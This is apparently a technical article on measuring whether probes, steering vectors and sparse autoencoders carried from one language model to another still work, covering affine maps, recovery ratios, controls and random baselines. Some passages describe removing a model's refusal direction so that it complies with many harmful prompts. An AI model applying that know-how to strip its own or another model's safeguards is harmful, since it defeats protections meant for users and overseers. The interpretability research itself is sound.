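# Measuring whether an interpretability tool has successfully transferred to a new model

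## What it means to carry an interpretability tool to a new model

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. For large language models, much of the practical work uses small tools that researchers fit to the numbers the model computes internally. One tool might detect false statements in a text, another might make the model refuse requests, and a third might split the model's internal state into thousands of parts. Researchers build each tool inside one model. But new models arrive every few months, and rebuilding a tool takes labelled examples or a lot of computing, so people reuse it in a fine-tuned version of the same model, a larger model from the same family, or sometimes an unrelated model from another developer.

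A carried tool is an interpretability tool that researchers built in one model, the source, and reuse in another, the target. A native tool is the same kind of tool built directly in the target, and it serves as the reference for what the carried tool could have achieved. Researchers have to test whether a carried tool works, and the result depends heavily on how they define "works".

### Activations and the residual stream

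A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations, and most interpretability tools attach to one particular set of activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as a set of layers that communicate through a residual stream, a vector at each token that equals the token's initial embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds a linear projection of its result back in. The width of the stream, $d$, ranges from hundreds of coordinates in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Here $h$ denotes the residual-stream vector at one token after one chosen layer.

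Because layers read from and write to the residual stream only through linear maps, its coordinates are in principle arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that if you apply any invertible matrix to the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it accordingly, the model computes the same function with completely different numbers inside. So there is no reason to expect a given coordinate to represent the same thing in two models trained from separate random starts, and copying a direction between them number by number is meaningless even when their widths match.

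In practice, trained transformers partly favour their own axes. Some coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, and the 2023 work provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's update separately. This doesn't make copying work, because large features tend to line up with some axis in each model, but not necessarily the same one.

### Probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

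A probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. It gives each activation $h$ the score $w^\top h + c$, where $w$ is a direction and $c$ is a constant, and a score above zero counts as "concept present". Researchers usually fit $w$ and $c$ by logistic regression on labelled examples, such as true and false answers.

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that researchers add to the stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The standard choice of $v$ is a mean difference, which is the average activation over texts that show the concept minus the average over texts that don't. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) builds a refusal direction this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding this direction makes a model decline harmless requests, and removing it from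 the stream makes the model comply with many harmful ones.

A probe direction and a steering vector are both lists of $d$ numbers, and people often use one as the other. They can differ even within a single model. If two classes of activations share a within-class covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta\mu$, the linear score that separates them best uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, while the usual steering vector is $\Delta\mu$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares a family of directions between these two and finds that the best probe and the best steering direction lie at different points in that family.

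A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, needs no labels at all. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many learned ones. An encoder turns $h$ into a vector $z$ with many more entries than $h$ has, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

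Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that detects latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent writes. Training minimises the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Researchers then work out what a latent stands for, typically from the texts on which it is active. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising its activation pushes the model's output towards the bridge. This is also steering, which *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) writes as adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the stream.

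As a toy example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and the dictionary has three latents. The encoder rows are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, each with bias $-1$. The decoder columns are the same three directions, the decoder bias is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For $h = (3, 0.5)$, the encoder computes $3-1=2$, $0.5-1=-0.5$ and $-3-1=-4$, so $z=(2,0,0)$ and only the first latent is active. The decoder returns $2\cdot(1,0)+(0.5,0.5)=(2.5,0.5)$, which differs from $h$ by 0.5 in the first coordinate, so the squared error is 0.25.

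### Three ways a tool arrives

The simplest option is to reuse the tool unchanged. This makes sense when the target model is derived from the source, as a chat model is from its base model, because fine-tuning starts from the base weights and the chat model inherits the coordinates. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took dictionaries trained on the middle layers of three base models and ran them unchanged on the chat versions. This approach assumes that fine-tuning has changed the residual stream very little. That assumption can fail, as it did for Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model whose weights differ unusually much between the base and chat versions.

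When the two models have different widths or were trained separately, the tool has to pass through a map, a function (usually affine) that turns one model's activations into the other's on the same text. To fit one, researchers run both models on the same unlabelled text, pair up the activations, and solve a regression. They have to decide which layers and which tokens to pair. For layers, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fix a layer in the smaller model and search the larger one for the layer whose activations correlate with it best, whereas Armstrong and colleagues use the same relative depth in both. For tokens, Chen and colleagues stay within model families that share a tokenizer, so every position has a partner. Armstrong and colleagues work across five families and use only the last token of each prompt, which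 exists however the tokenizer splits the text.

Fitting a map takes much less computation than training a dictionary from scratch. With the activations already stored, one of Chen and colleagues' estimates is about $1.4\times10^{15}$ arithmetic operations for the map and $1.2\times10^{17}$ for the dictionary. For probes and steering vectors, which need little computation anyway, a map is attractive because it requires no labelled examples for the target model.

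The last route is to train the carried tool further on the target model. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned a base-model dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations and got one comparable to a dictionary trained on 800 million. Chen and colleagues initialized a larger model's dictionary from a smaller model's, which reduced computation by roughly 30 to 50 per cent at high reconstruction quality. The final quality of such a tool is weak evidence of transfer, because training from random weights would also have produced a decent dictionary. Better evidence is how much training was saved by starting from the carried tool, and how far the latents moved from where they began.

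### How each tool passes through a map

Suppose that researchers have fitted two affine maps between the source activation $h_S$ and the target activation $h_T$ on the same text, one in each direction:

$$h_T \approx M_{S\to T}\,h_S + b_{S\to T}, \qquad h_S \approx M_{T\to S}\,h_T + b_{T\to S}.$$

The second map is not the inverse of the first. No inverse exists when the widths differ. Even at equal widths, two separate regressions don't undo each other unless the fit is perfect, because each predicts only the part of its target that its input determines. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps independently by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries. Chen and colleagues train them together and penalize round trips that don't return to their starting point.

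A steering vector is a displacement, so the question is where the map sends a shift. Move the source activation from $h_S$ to $h_S + v$ and the mapped activation moves by

$$\left(M_{S\to T}(h_S+v)+b_{S\to T}\right)-\left(M_{S\to T}h_S+b_{S\to T}\right)=M_{S\to T}\,v.$$

The offset cancels, and $v_T = M_{S\to T}\,v$. This result requires an affine map. Under a curved map, such as a nonlinear autoencoder, the shift would depend on the starting activation, so a steering vector would have no single image in the target. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses affine maps to carry steering vectors from small models to large ones, whereas related work had relied mainly on autoencoders.

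The map carries a vector's direction, but its length has to be set separately for each model. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker use, the residual stream has a typical norm of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5 9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a vector long enough to overwhelm one model would have almost no effect on another. They therefore rescale the carried vector to unit length and set its strength as a fraction of the target's own activation norm. Chen and colleagues also renormalise the vector and recompute the steering strength in the target.

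A probe is a rule for scoring activations, and the target's activations are what it now has to score. So the substitution runs the other way. Write the source activation in terms of the target's and insert it in the score:

$$w^\top h_S + c \;\approx\; w^\top\!\left(M_{T\to S}\,h_T+b_{T\to S}\right)+c \;=\; \left(M_{T\to S}^\top w\right)^{\!\top} h_T + \left(c + w^\top b_{T\to S}\right).$$

The carried probe is the source probe multiplied by the transpose of the target-to-source map, $w_T = M_{T\to S}^\top w$. The map's offset no longer cancels and shifts every score by the same amount. This doesn't affect how examples are ranked, but it can change which ones fall above a fixed decision threshold.

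Suppose the target represents everything in the toy stream as the source does, except that its first coordinate is twice as large, so that $(3, 0.5)$ becomes $(6, 0.5)$ and $(1,3)$ becomes $(2,3)$. The direction $(1,1)$ then transfers differently as a steering vector than as a probe. As a steering vector it should become $(2,1)$, because a shift of one unit in the source's first coordinate is a shift of two in the target's. As a probe it gives the two source activations scores of 3.5 and 4, and the transpose rule turns it into $(0.5, 1)$, which gives the target activations the same scores. Transferring the probe like a steering vector would instead give $(2,1)$ and scores of 12.5 and 7, which reverses the order of the two activations.

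Steering vectors and probes follow different rules when coordinates change, much like a distance and a fare per unit of distance. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the number for a journey's length by a thousand, but the fare per unit must be divided by a thousand to keep the total the same. A steering vector changes like the distance, and a probe changes like the fare. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states the general rule that when an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates, a displacement $v$, such as a steering vector, becomes $Av$ and a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. It also states that there is no principled way to convert one into the other without extra structure, such as a chosen way of measuring angles and lengths. The two rules agree when the map only rotates or reflects. They also agree when researchers reuse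 a tool unchanged, since this treats the map as the identity, which may be why the distinction seldom comes up in work on fine-tuned models.

The transpose rule has one legitimate exception. Armstrong and colleagues map the activations of the prompts that defined a probe and rebuild it from the mapped points, rather than transporting the finished probe. For a mean difference, this is the same as sending the vector forward, up to length, and they use the result for detection (as a sentiment probe) as well as for steering. The rebuilt probe is a new classifier in the target's coordinates and can rank examples differently from the source probe. Both procedures are valid, but they carry different things, so a write-up should state which one it used.

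A dictionary needs both rules because its encoder reads activations and its decoder writes them. Chen and colleagues derive the carried dictionary by mapping the target model's activation into the source model's space, running the source dictionary on it, and mapping the reconstruction back.

$$\hat h_T = M_{S\to T}\!\left[W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(M_{T\to S}h_T+b_{T\to S})+b_{\text{enc}}\right)+b_{\text{dec}}\right]+b_{S\to T}$$

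Everything outside $\sigma$ is affine, so the terms collect into a new dictionary that works directly on the target:

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}M_{T\to S}, \qquad b_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{T\to S}+b_{\text{enc}},$$
$$W_{\text{dec}}' = M_{S\to T}W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{dec}}' = M_{S\to T}\,b_{\text{dec}}+b_{S\to T}.$$

Chen and colleagues write activations as rows, so their products appear in the opposite order. The probe rule transforms each encoder row, and the steering rule transforms each decoder column. In the toy case, the first latent's detecting direction shrinks from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0)$ while its writing direction grows to $(2,0)$. On the target activation $(6, 0.5)$, the latents are $(2,0,0)$, exactly as in the source, and the reconstruction is $(5, 0.5)$. The squared error rises from 0.25 to 1 even though the latents are the same. Yao and colleagues state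 that, in general, a change of coordinates can leave every latent activation unchanged, but it preserves squared error in all cases only if it preserves lengths.

Real pairs of models add further complications. Even a perfect source dictionary can reconstruct the target activation only as well as the round trip through both maps does, which is one reason Chen and colleagues penalise round-trip error. The formulas fit less neatly when a dictionary normalises its input before encoding, and Chen and colleagues passed over a public set of GPT-2 dictionaries for that reason. A dictionary from a source of width $d_S$ can also detect and write along at most $d_S$ dimensions of the target. Carried from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, it covers at most 768 of the 1,024 dimensions, and only further training in the target can raise that limit, whatever map is used.

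### Three things that "it transferred" can mean

A report that a tool transferred may mean that it still describes the target's activations, that it still detects the concept, or that it still controls the behaviour. These are separate claims. A dictionary can reconstruct nearly all of an activation but lose the one faint direction that a user cares about. A probe can detect a trace of a concept that the target's later layers don't use. A steering vector can change behaviour through something other than the concept it was derived from.

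Lee and colleagues make a similar division in research on single models. An influential 2024 formulation by Park and colleagues distinguishes three claims about a concept: that all its examples share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure it, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues prove that the three coincide under a suitable inner product. But their proof covers only the final layer, just before the model turns its state into a prediction, and the tools discussed here mostly work on the middle layers. So no theorem lets us treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another in those layers.

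| Claim | Yardsticks | What a good value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Still describes the activations | Reconstruction error; the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Whether any single latent has kept its meaning |
| Still detects the concept | Agreement between latents on the same text; probe accuracy next to the native probe | Whether later layers use the direction |
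| Still controls the behaviour | Steering strength next to the native vector and to random directions; the effect of removing the direction | Whether the effect runs through the same mechanism as in the source |

The prediction loss doesn't fit perfectly in the first row. Because it depends on the later layers, it reflects how much errors affect the output, not just their size. But it still evaluates the dictionary as a whole.

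How many rows matter depends on the use. A team that wants a monitor for deceptive answers needs only the middle row. A dictionary needs more rows, because people use it to describe activations, to flag a concept through one latent's encoder row, and to steer through that latent's decoder column. Those uses depend on different weights, carried to the target by different maps, and one map can be good while the other is poor.

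## Setting the references and controls before measuring

The carried tool's score on any measure in the table above means little without a ceiling, which is the score of a native tool in the same target, and a floor, which is the score with no tool or a meaningless one. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Agarwal carried steering vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The win rate (how often steering has an effect) was 71.0 per cent for the carried vectors, 68.0 per cent for the native vectors and 65.7 per cent for the baseline. The floor and ceiling are only 2.3 points apart, and the carried vectors' advantage wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.14$). So the 71.0 per cent is almost no evidence that the concept moved between models.

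### The recovery ratio

Armstrong and colleagues combine the three scores into one ratio, which they call recovery:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

Here $E$ is whatever the yardstick measures, and $E_0$ is its value at baseline. Suppose a model refuses 5 per cent of harmless prompts with no intervention, 80 per cent with its native refusal vector and 65 per cent with a carried one. Recovery is $(65-5)/(80-5) = 60/75$, or 80 per cent. Now suppose a random direction of the same length makes the model refuse 40 per cent of the prompts. That direction contains no information about refusal, yet it recovers $35/75$, or 47 per cent. If we use 40 as the baseline instead of 5, the carried vector recovers $(65-40)/(80-40)$, or 62.5 per cent. It's better to report the control's recovery next to the tool's than to build it into the ratio, so that the reader can see both numbers.

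The baseline can be higher than the score of a useless tool. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' tests, a direction ranks candidate answers to questions, and $E_0$ is the accuracy of the model's ordinary zero-shot scoring. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B gets 53 per cent with zero-shot scoring and 69 per cent with its native direction. A meaningless direction would get about 25 per cent, since nearly all the questions have four options, and its recovery would be $(25-53)/(69-53)$, or −175 per cent. So a transferred tool with zero recovery on ARC is still much better than guessing, whereas zero recovery in the refusal test means the tool does nothing.

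For probes, the natural baseline is chance. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker subtract 0.5 from both the carried and the native AUROC before dividing. If the carried probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the native one 0.97, plain division gives 93 per cent and the corrected ratio gives $0.40/0.47$, or 85 per cent. Even that flatters the carried probe, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and good probes crowd together near the top. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also convert each AUROC to

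$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If both classes' scores follow normal distributions of equal width, $d'$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The two probes in the example have $d'$ of 1.81 and 2.66, a ratio of 68 per cent. In Sadeghi and Becker's own experiments, carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the native above-chance AUROC but only 65 to 79 per cent of the native $d'$. A claim like "the probe kept 85 per cent of its performance" is incomplete without the scale.

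Recovery can also exceed 100 per cent, because the native tool used as the reference need not be the best possible one. When Armstrong and colleagues removed Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction from its residual stream, the model still refused 23 per cent of harmful prompts, and transferred directions often did better.

### Deciding which targets to include

The recovery ratio is unreliable when the native tool has little effect. In Agarwal's experiment, recovery would be $(71.0-65.7)/(68.0-65.7)$, or 230 per cent, because the denominator is small. When the native tool lowers accuracy, the ratio's sign is reversed. Llama-3.2-1B scores 37 per cent on ARC with no tool and 34 per cent with its native direction. A transferred direction that raised accuracy to 40 per cent would have a recovery of −100 per cent, and one that lowered it to 31 per cent would have +200 per cent.

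Averaging recovery over targets can mislead when one target has a small native gain. Suppose the carried tool gains 48 points on a target where the native gain is 60, and 6 points on another where the native gain is 2. The recoveries are 80 and 300 per cent, which average 190 per cent. Dividing the total carried gain by the total native gain instead gives $54/62$, or 87 per cent.

A study needs a rule about which targets count, based only on the native tool and written down before anyone looks at the carried one. Armstrong and colleagues include a model as a target for refusal steering only if it refuses at least half of harmful prompts without steering and its native direction raises refusal of harmless prompts by at least 30 points. Mistral-7B refuses only 9 per cent of harmful prompts, so they use it as a source but never as a refusal target. For question answering, the native direction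 has to beat zero-shot scoring by 5 points, which excludes the two smallest models on ARC. For sentiment, they report the carried probe's accuracy minus the native probe's instead of a ratio, because one native probe gets only 67 per cent where chance is 50.

After the main run, they added a rule that excluded Gemma-2-27B from the ablation test. This test removes the refusal direction and counts how many harmful prompts the model still refuses. Removing Gemma's own direction stopped the refusals but also made every response repetitive. Late exclusions are a reason for suspicion, so it matters that they also published the averages with Gemma included. Including it changed recovery from 71 to 72 per cent for the map fitted on ordinary questions, and from 82 to 75 per cent for the map also fitted on unlabelled task prompts.

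The native tool may be weak only at the chosen layer, so it is worth testing at other layers before excluding a model. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal direction induces no refusals at a quarter or half of the model's depth, at any strength, but at three quarters it makes the model refuse every harmless prompt. If Armstrong and colleagues had tested only at half depth, they would have concluded that this model has no refusal direction to recover.

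Measuring transfer also requires a rule for whether the tool works well enough on its source. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trains grammar probes on 17 languages inside a model and applies each probe to the other 16 languages. Four of the probes score at or below chance in their own language, so they have nothing to transfer. Probes are less reliable in languages that are grammatically distant from the rest ($r=-0.74$), and transfer also falls with distance ($r=-0.66$), so some of what looks like a failure to transfer may just be bad probes. Requiring a minimum number of training examples wouldn't solve this, because Basque has the fewest examples, 163, and its probe reaches 0.755, above all four failures.

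Error bars also depend on the choice of models. Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, but the pairs share models, so they aren't independent experiments. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, refusal recovery for the ordinary-question map averages 54 per cent, with an interval of 47 to 59 if they resample pairs and 37 to 70 if they resample models. The wider interval is the relevant one for generalizing to a twelfth model.

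### The controls

Each control copies the carried tool in every respect except one. If the tool clearly beats the control, that one difference matters.

| Control | How to build it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Draw a random vector in the target's space and scale it to the tool's length | Any push of this size would change the behaviour |
| Orthogonal direction | Do the same, then subtract the part along the native direction | A direction that shares nothing with the native one would do as well |
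| Mapped-random direction | Send a random source direction through the same map | The map turns any input into something to which the target reacts |
| Shuffled-pair map | Refit the map after mixing up which target activation belongs to which source activation | The averages and spread of the activations explain the result, with no text-by-text match |
| Wrong layer | Apply the tool at a depth far from the map's own | The effect has nothing to do with what the target represents at that depth |
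| Permuted labels | Rebuild the source tool after shuffling its labels | The fitting procedure, or a leak between training and test texts, produces the score |
| Majority class | Always predict the more common label | Class imbalance produces the accuracy |
| Untrained model | Repeat the procedure in a model with the same architecture and random weights | The input text and the architecture supply the signal without any learning |
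| Same-prompt native tool | Build the tool in the target from the same prompts | The target's own activations would have given the tool without a map |

In a wide residual stream, the random and orthogonal controls are nearly the same. The typical cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.016 for a stream of width 4,096, so removing the overlap with the mapped direction barely changes a random one. The mapped-random control is more informative for transfer. A ridge map tends to send its inputs towards the directions in which the target's activations vary most, and pushing along those directions could change behaviour whatever the input was. These controls do catch failures. Armstrong and colleagues cite an experiment by Syed in which random and orthogonal directions changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one.

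A random direction isn't necessarily neutral. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers a model towards or away from a category of story event labelled SOCIAL. At one of the higher strengths, a random direction lowered the SOCIAL measure by 6.58 points compared with no steering. Steering towards SOCIAL changed the measure by +23.70 points compared with the random direction, and steering away changed it by −17.78. Compared with no steering, the changes were +17.12 and −24.36, so steering away looks like the stronger effect instead. One random direction is also a small sample, and several would show how much their effects vary.

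Random controls have larger effects at higher steering strengths. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steers an image model with directions from 15 dictionaries. At the strength chosen in advance, the random control recovered 13.4 per cent and every dictionary beat it. At 1.5 times that strength and above, the random control reached 48 per cent. The best recovery from a sweep of strengths would therefore have mostly reflected general disturbance of the model.

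The shuffled-pair control is easy to run because it needs no new activations. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on 600 prompts and measured its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target's activations that the map predicts on new prompts. $R^2$ was 0.27 at middle depth with the correct pairs, but −1.44 with shuffled pairs, which is worse than always guessing the average activation.

Permuted labels matter most when there are few training examples. A linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can usually fit any labelling perfectly, so its accuracy on the training texts is uninformative. On held-out texts, a probe trained on permuted labels should score at chance. If it scores higher, information has leaked between the splits.

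The majority-class control can change whether a transfer looks successful. Suppose that 90 per cent of answers are honest, the carried probe is 91 per cent accurate and the native probe is 97 per cent accurate. With a floor of 50 per cent, recovery is $41/47$, or 87 per cent. But always answering "honest" gives 90 per cent accuracy. Using that as the floor, recovery is $1/7$, or 14 per cent.

An untrained model often scores well above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches raw activation coordinates for ones that detect a concept, then repeats the search in models with random weights. The random-weight models score 0.608 in Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.603 in Gemma 3-4B and 0.679 in Mistral 7B, compared with 0.801, 0.763 and 0.844 for the trained models. The proposed explanation is that similar input tokens have similar embeddings, and this similarity survives a pass through random weights.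 In Mistral, the random-weight model's margin over chance is about half the trained model's ($0.179/0.344$).

The last control in the table tests whether carrying a tool over has any advantage over building it in the target model. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built in the target from the same prompts did about as well as the carried one. This isn't evidence against a shared mechanism between the two models, but it means the map saved no labelling.

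### Comparing at equal side effect

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to most others. A random vector of equal length is therefore often a weak control, since it may do worse simply because it barely changes the output. The same problem affects the comparison between carried and native vectors, where one may look stronger only because it disturbs the model more.

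Sadeghi and Becker's solution is to compare directions at the same side effect, which they measure as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral text:

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\sum_{t}p_0(t\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(t\mid x)}{p_T(t\mid x)}$$

$N$ is a set of neutral sentences (the paper uses 200 from Wikipedia), $t$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities without and with the intervention. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the intervention changes nothing. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and steering shifts them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.7)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.3)$, about 0.026.

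They then set a budget for $K$ in each target, equal to the side effect of the native vector at a moderate strength, and compare every direction at that budget. To do this, they steer at six strengths, find the two whose side effects lie on either side of the budget, and interpolate the steering effect linearly in $\sqrt{K}$, because $K$ grows with the square of the strength for small pushes. For example, suppose two neighbouring strengths have side effects of 0.01 and 0.04 and steering effects of 1.0 and 2.2, and the budget is 0.0225. The square root of the budget, 0.15, is halfway between those of the side effects, 0.1 and 0.2, so the steering effect at the budget is 1.6.

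Random directions have some effect under this stricter comparison. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" and examined questions the models had got wrong with low confidence. The native direction raised abstention on these questions by 44, 30 and 18 points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. In the second model, the random direction had 30 per cent of the native effect, presumably because almost any steering can change a low-confidence answer.

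In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested native steering vectors in four models against random directions of equal length, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions with a matched KL divergence on unrelated text. The real vectors beat all three by a wide margin. Raj also capped the loss on three general benchmarks at 1, 3 or 5 points. He chose the steering strength on one set of data, froze it, and checked on new data whether the steering still worked and the loss stayed within the limit. Only 37.5 per cent of the settings passed at the 1-point limit, against 72.7 per cent at 3 points and 76.8 per cent at 5. A strength that looked safe during selection was often not safe on new data, which is a good reason to select and test on separate data.

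Neither budget accounts for all disruption. Equal $K$ on Wikipedia sentences doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself, and some of Raj's settings passed all three benchmarks but still damaged abilities those benchmarks didn't test.

### Random baselines for dictionaries

Dictionaries have no obvious equivalent of a random direction, and for years researchers mostly judged dictionary scores without such a baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then trained three restricted versions on the same data. The frozen-decoder version keeps its writing directions at random values throughout training, and the frozen-encoder version does the same with its detecting directions. In the soft-frozen version, the writing directions can change, but each must keep a cosine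 similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these with the ordinary SAEs on four scores. Explained variance is one minus FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained. For automatic interpretability, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new texts will. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept. Causal editing swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The last column below gives the recovery ratio for the best baseline, treated as if it were a carried tool.

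| Score | Floor | Trained SAE | Best random baseline | "Recovery" of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 93% |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 93% |
| Sparse probing | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 86% |
| Causal editing | about 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 105% |

The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so its floor is about 0.5, the score of an edit that does nothing.

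These are the best baseline results for each score, and no single baseline achieves all of them. The sparse probing figure comes from a frozen decoder, which has an explained variance of only 0.57, while the explained variance and editing figures come from the soft-frozen version. Across two models, three layers and three random seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training therefore helps, but only by a few points on scores that people had taken as proof of real features.

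Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features, about 20 of them active at a time, and the dictionaries were trained with the correct size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of 71 per cent. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per activation, found 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent. On real activations, however, frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as frozen versions of the other designs.

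In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained dictionaries on them normally. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially in the larger models, automatic interpretability scores were about as high as for the trained model. A control that fed the model fresh noise in place of each token scored near chance, so the metric can give low scores, and the high ones reflected structure in the text that random weights pass along. One common score, loss recovered (how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation), again has the weak-denominator problem. It is meaningless for a randomised model, which predicts terribly with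 or without the dictionary.

A carried dictionary therefore needs a stronger baseline than chance. Suppose it has an interpretability score of 0.88 in the target and the native dictionary scores 0.90. The carried dictionary then recovers 95 per cent of the native dictionary's advantage over chance. If the baseline is instead a partly random dictionary that scores 0.87, the recovery is $0.01/0.03$, or 33 per cent, and the denominator is so small that the ratio is mostly noise. For sparse probing, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.026, about as large as the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline. A transfer study should therefore train frozen baselines in the target, with the same data and several seeds, and draw conclusions only from scores on which the native dictionary is clearly ahead. It can also send a random source dictionary through the same maps, as the counterpart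 of a mapped-random direction.

Defenders of the metrics can rightly point out that the soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so training can turn a soft-frozen latent a long way towards a real feature. This room to turn doesn't fully explain the baseline's score, because when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible 0.6 to 0.31, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. But with a fully frozen decoder in the same layer, the editing score was about 0.56, close to that of an edit that does nothing. So on causal editing, at least in that layer, a trained dictionary is clearly better than one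 with truly random directions.

Heap and colleagues' result also has a fairly mundane explanation. Latents from random models tend to respond to one token or a handful of them, and "activates on this word" is an easy description to get right. In trained models, latents respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, a trend that random models don't show. The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens measures that range, and it separates trained from random models where the interpretability score fails. The score measures whether a description fits, which can happen without the model having learned anything.

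Some metrics distinguish trained dictionaries from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained dictionaries for an image model with an untrained dictionary and with random activations. Two scores based on human concept labels drop clearly in both random conditions, another barely changes, and one is higher for the untrained dictionary than for the trained ones.

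Another option is to train the dictionary again from a different random start and check whether each latent reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 layer and counted how often each latent had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Removing the latents that almost never reappeared did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents. They also found high interpretability scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, where latents didn't reappear across seeds. This suggests checking which source latents are stable before carrying a dictionary to a new model, because a latent that doesn't survive retraining in its own model is a poor test of transfer.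 Stability should also be compared with the value for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, in some cases with limited training, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds was within 1.5 per cent of that value even though reconstruction had apparently converged.

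## Measuring reconstruction error and downstream loss

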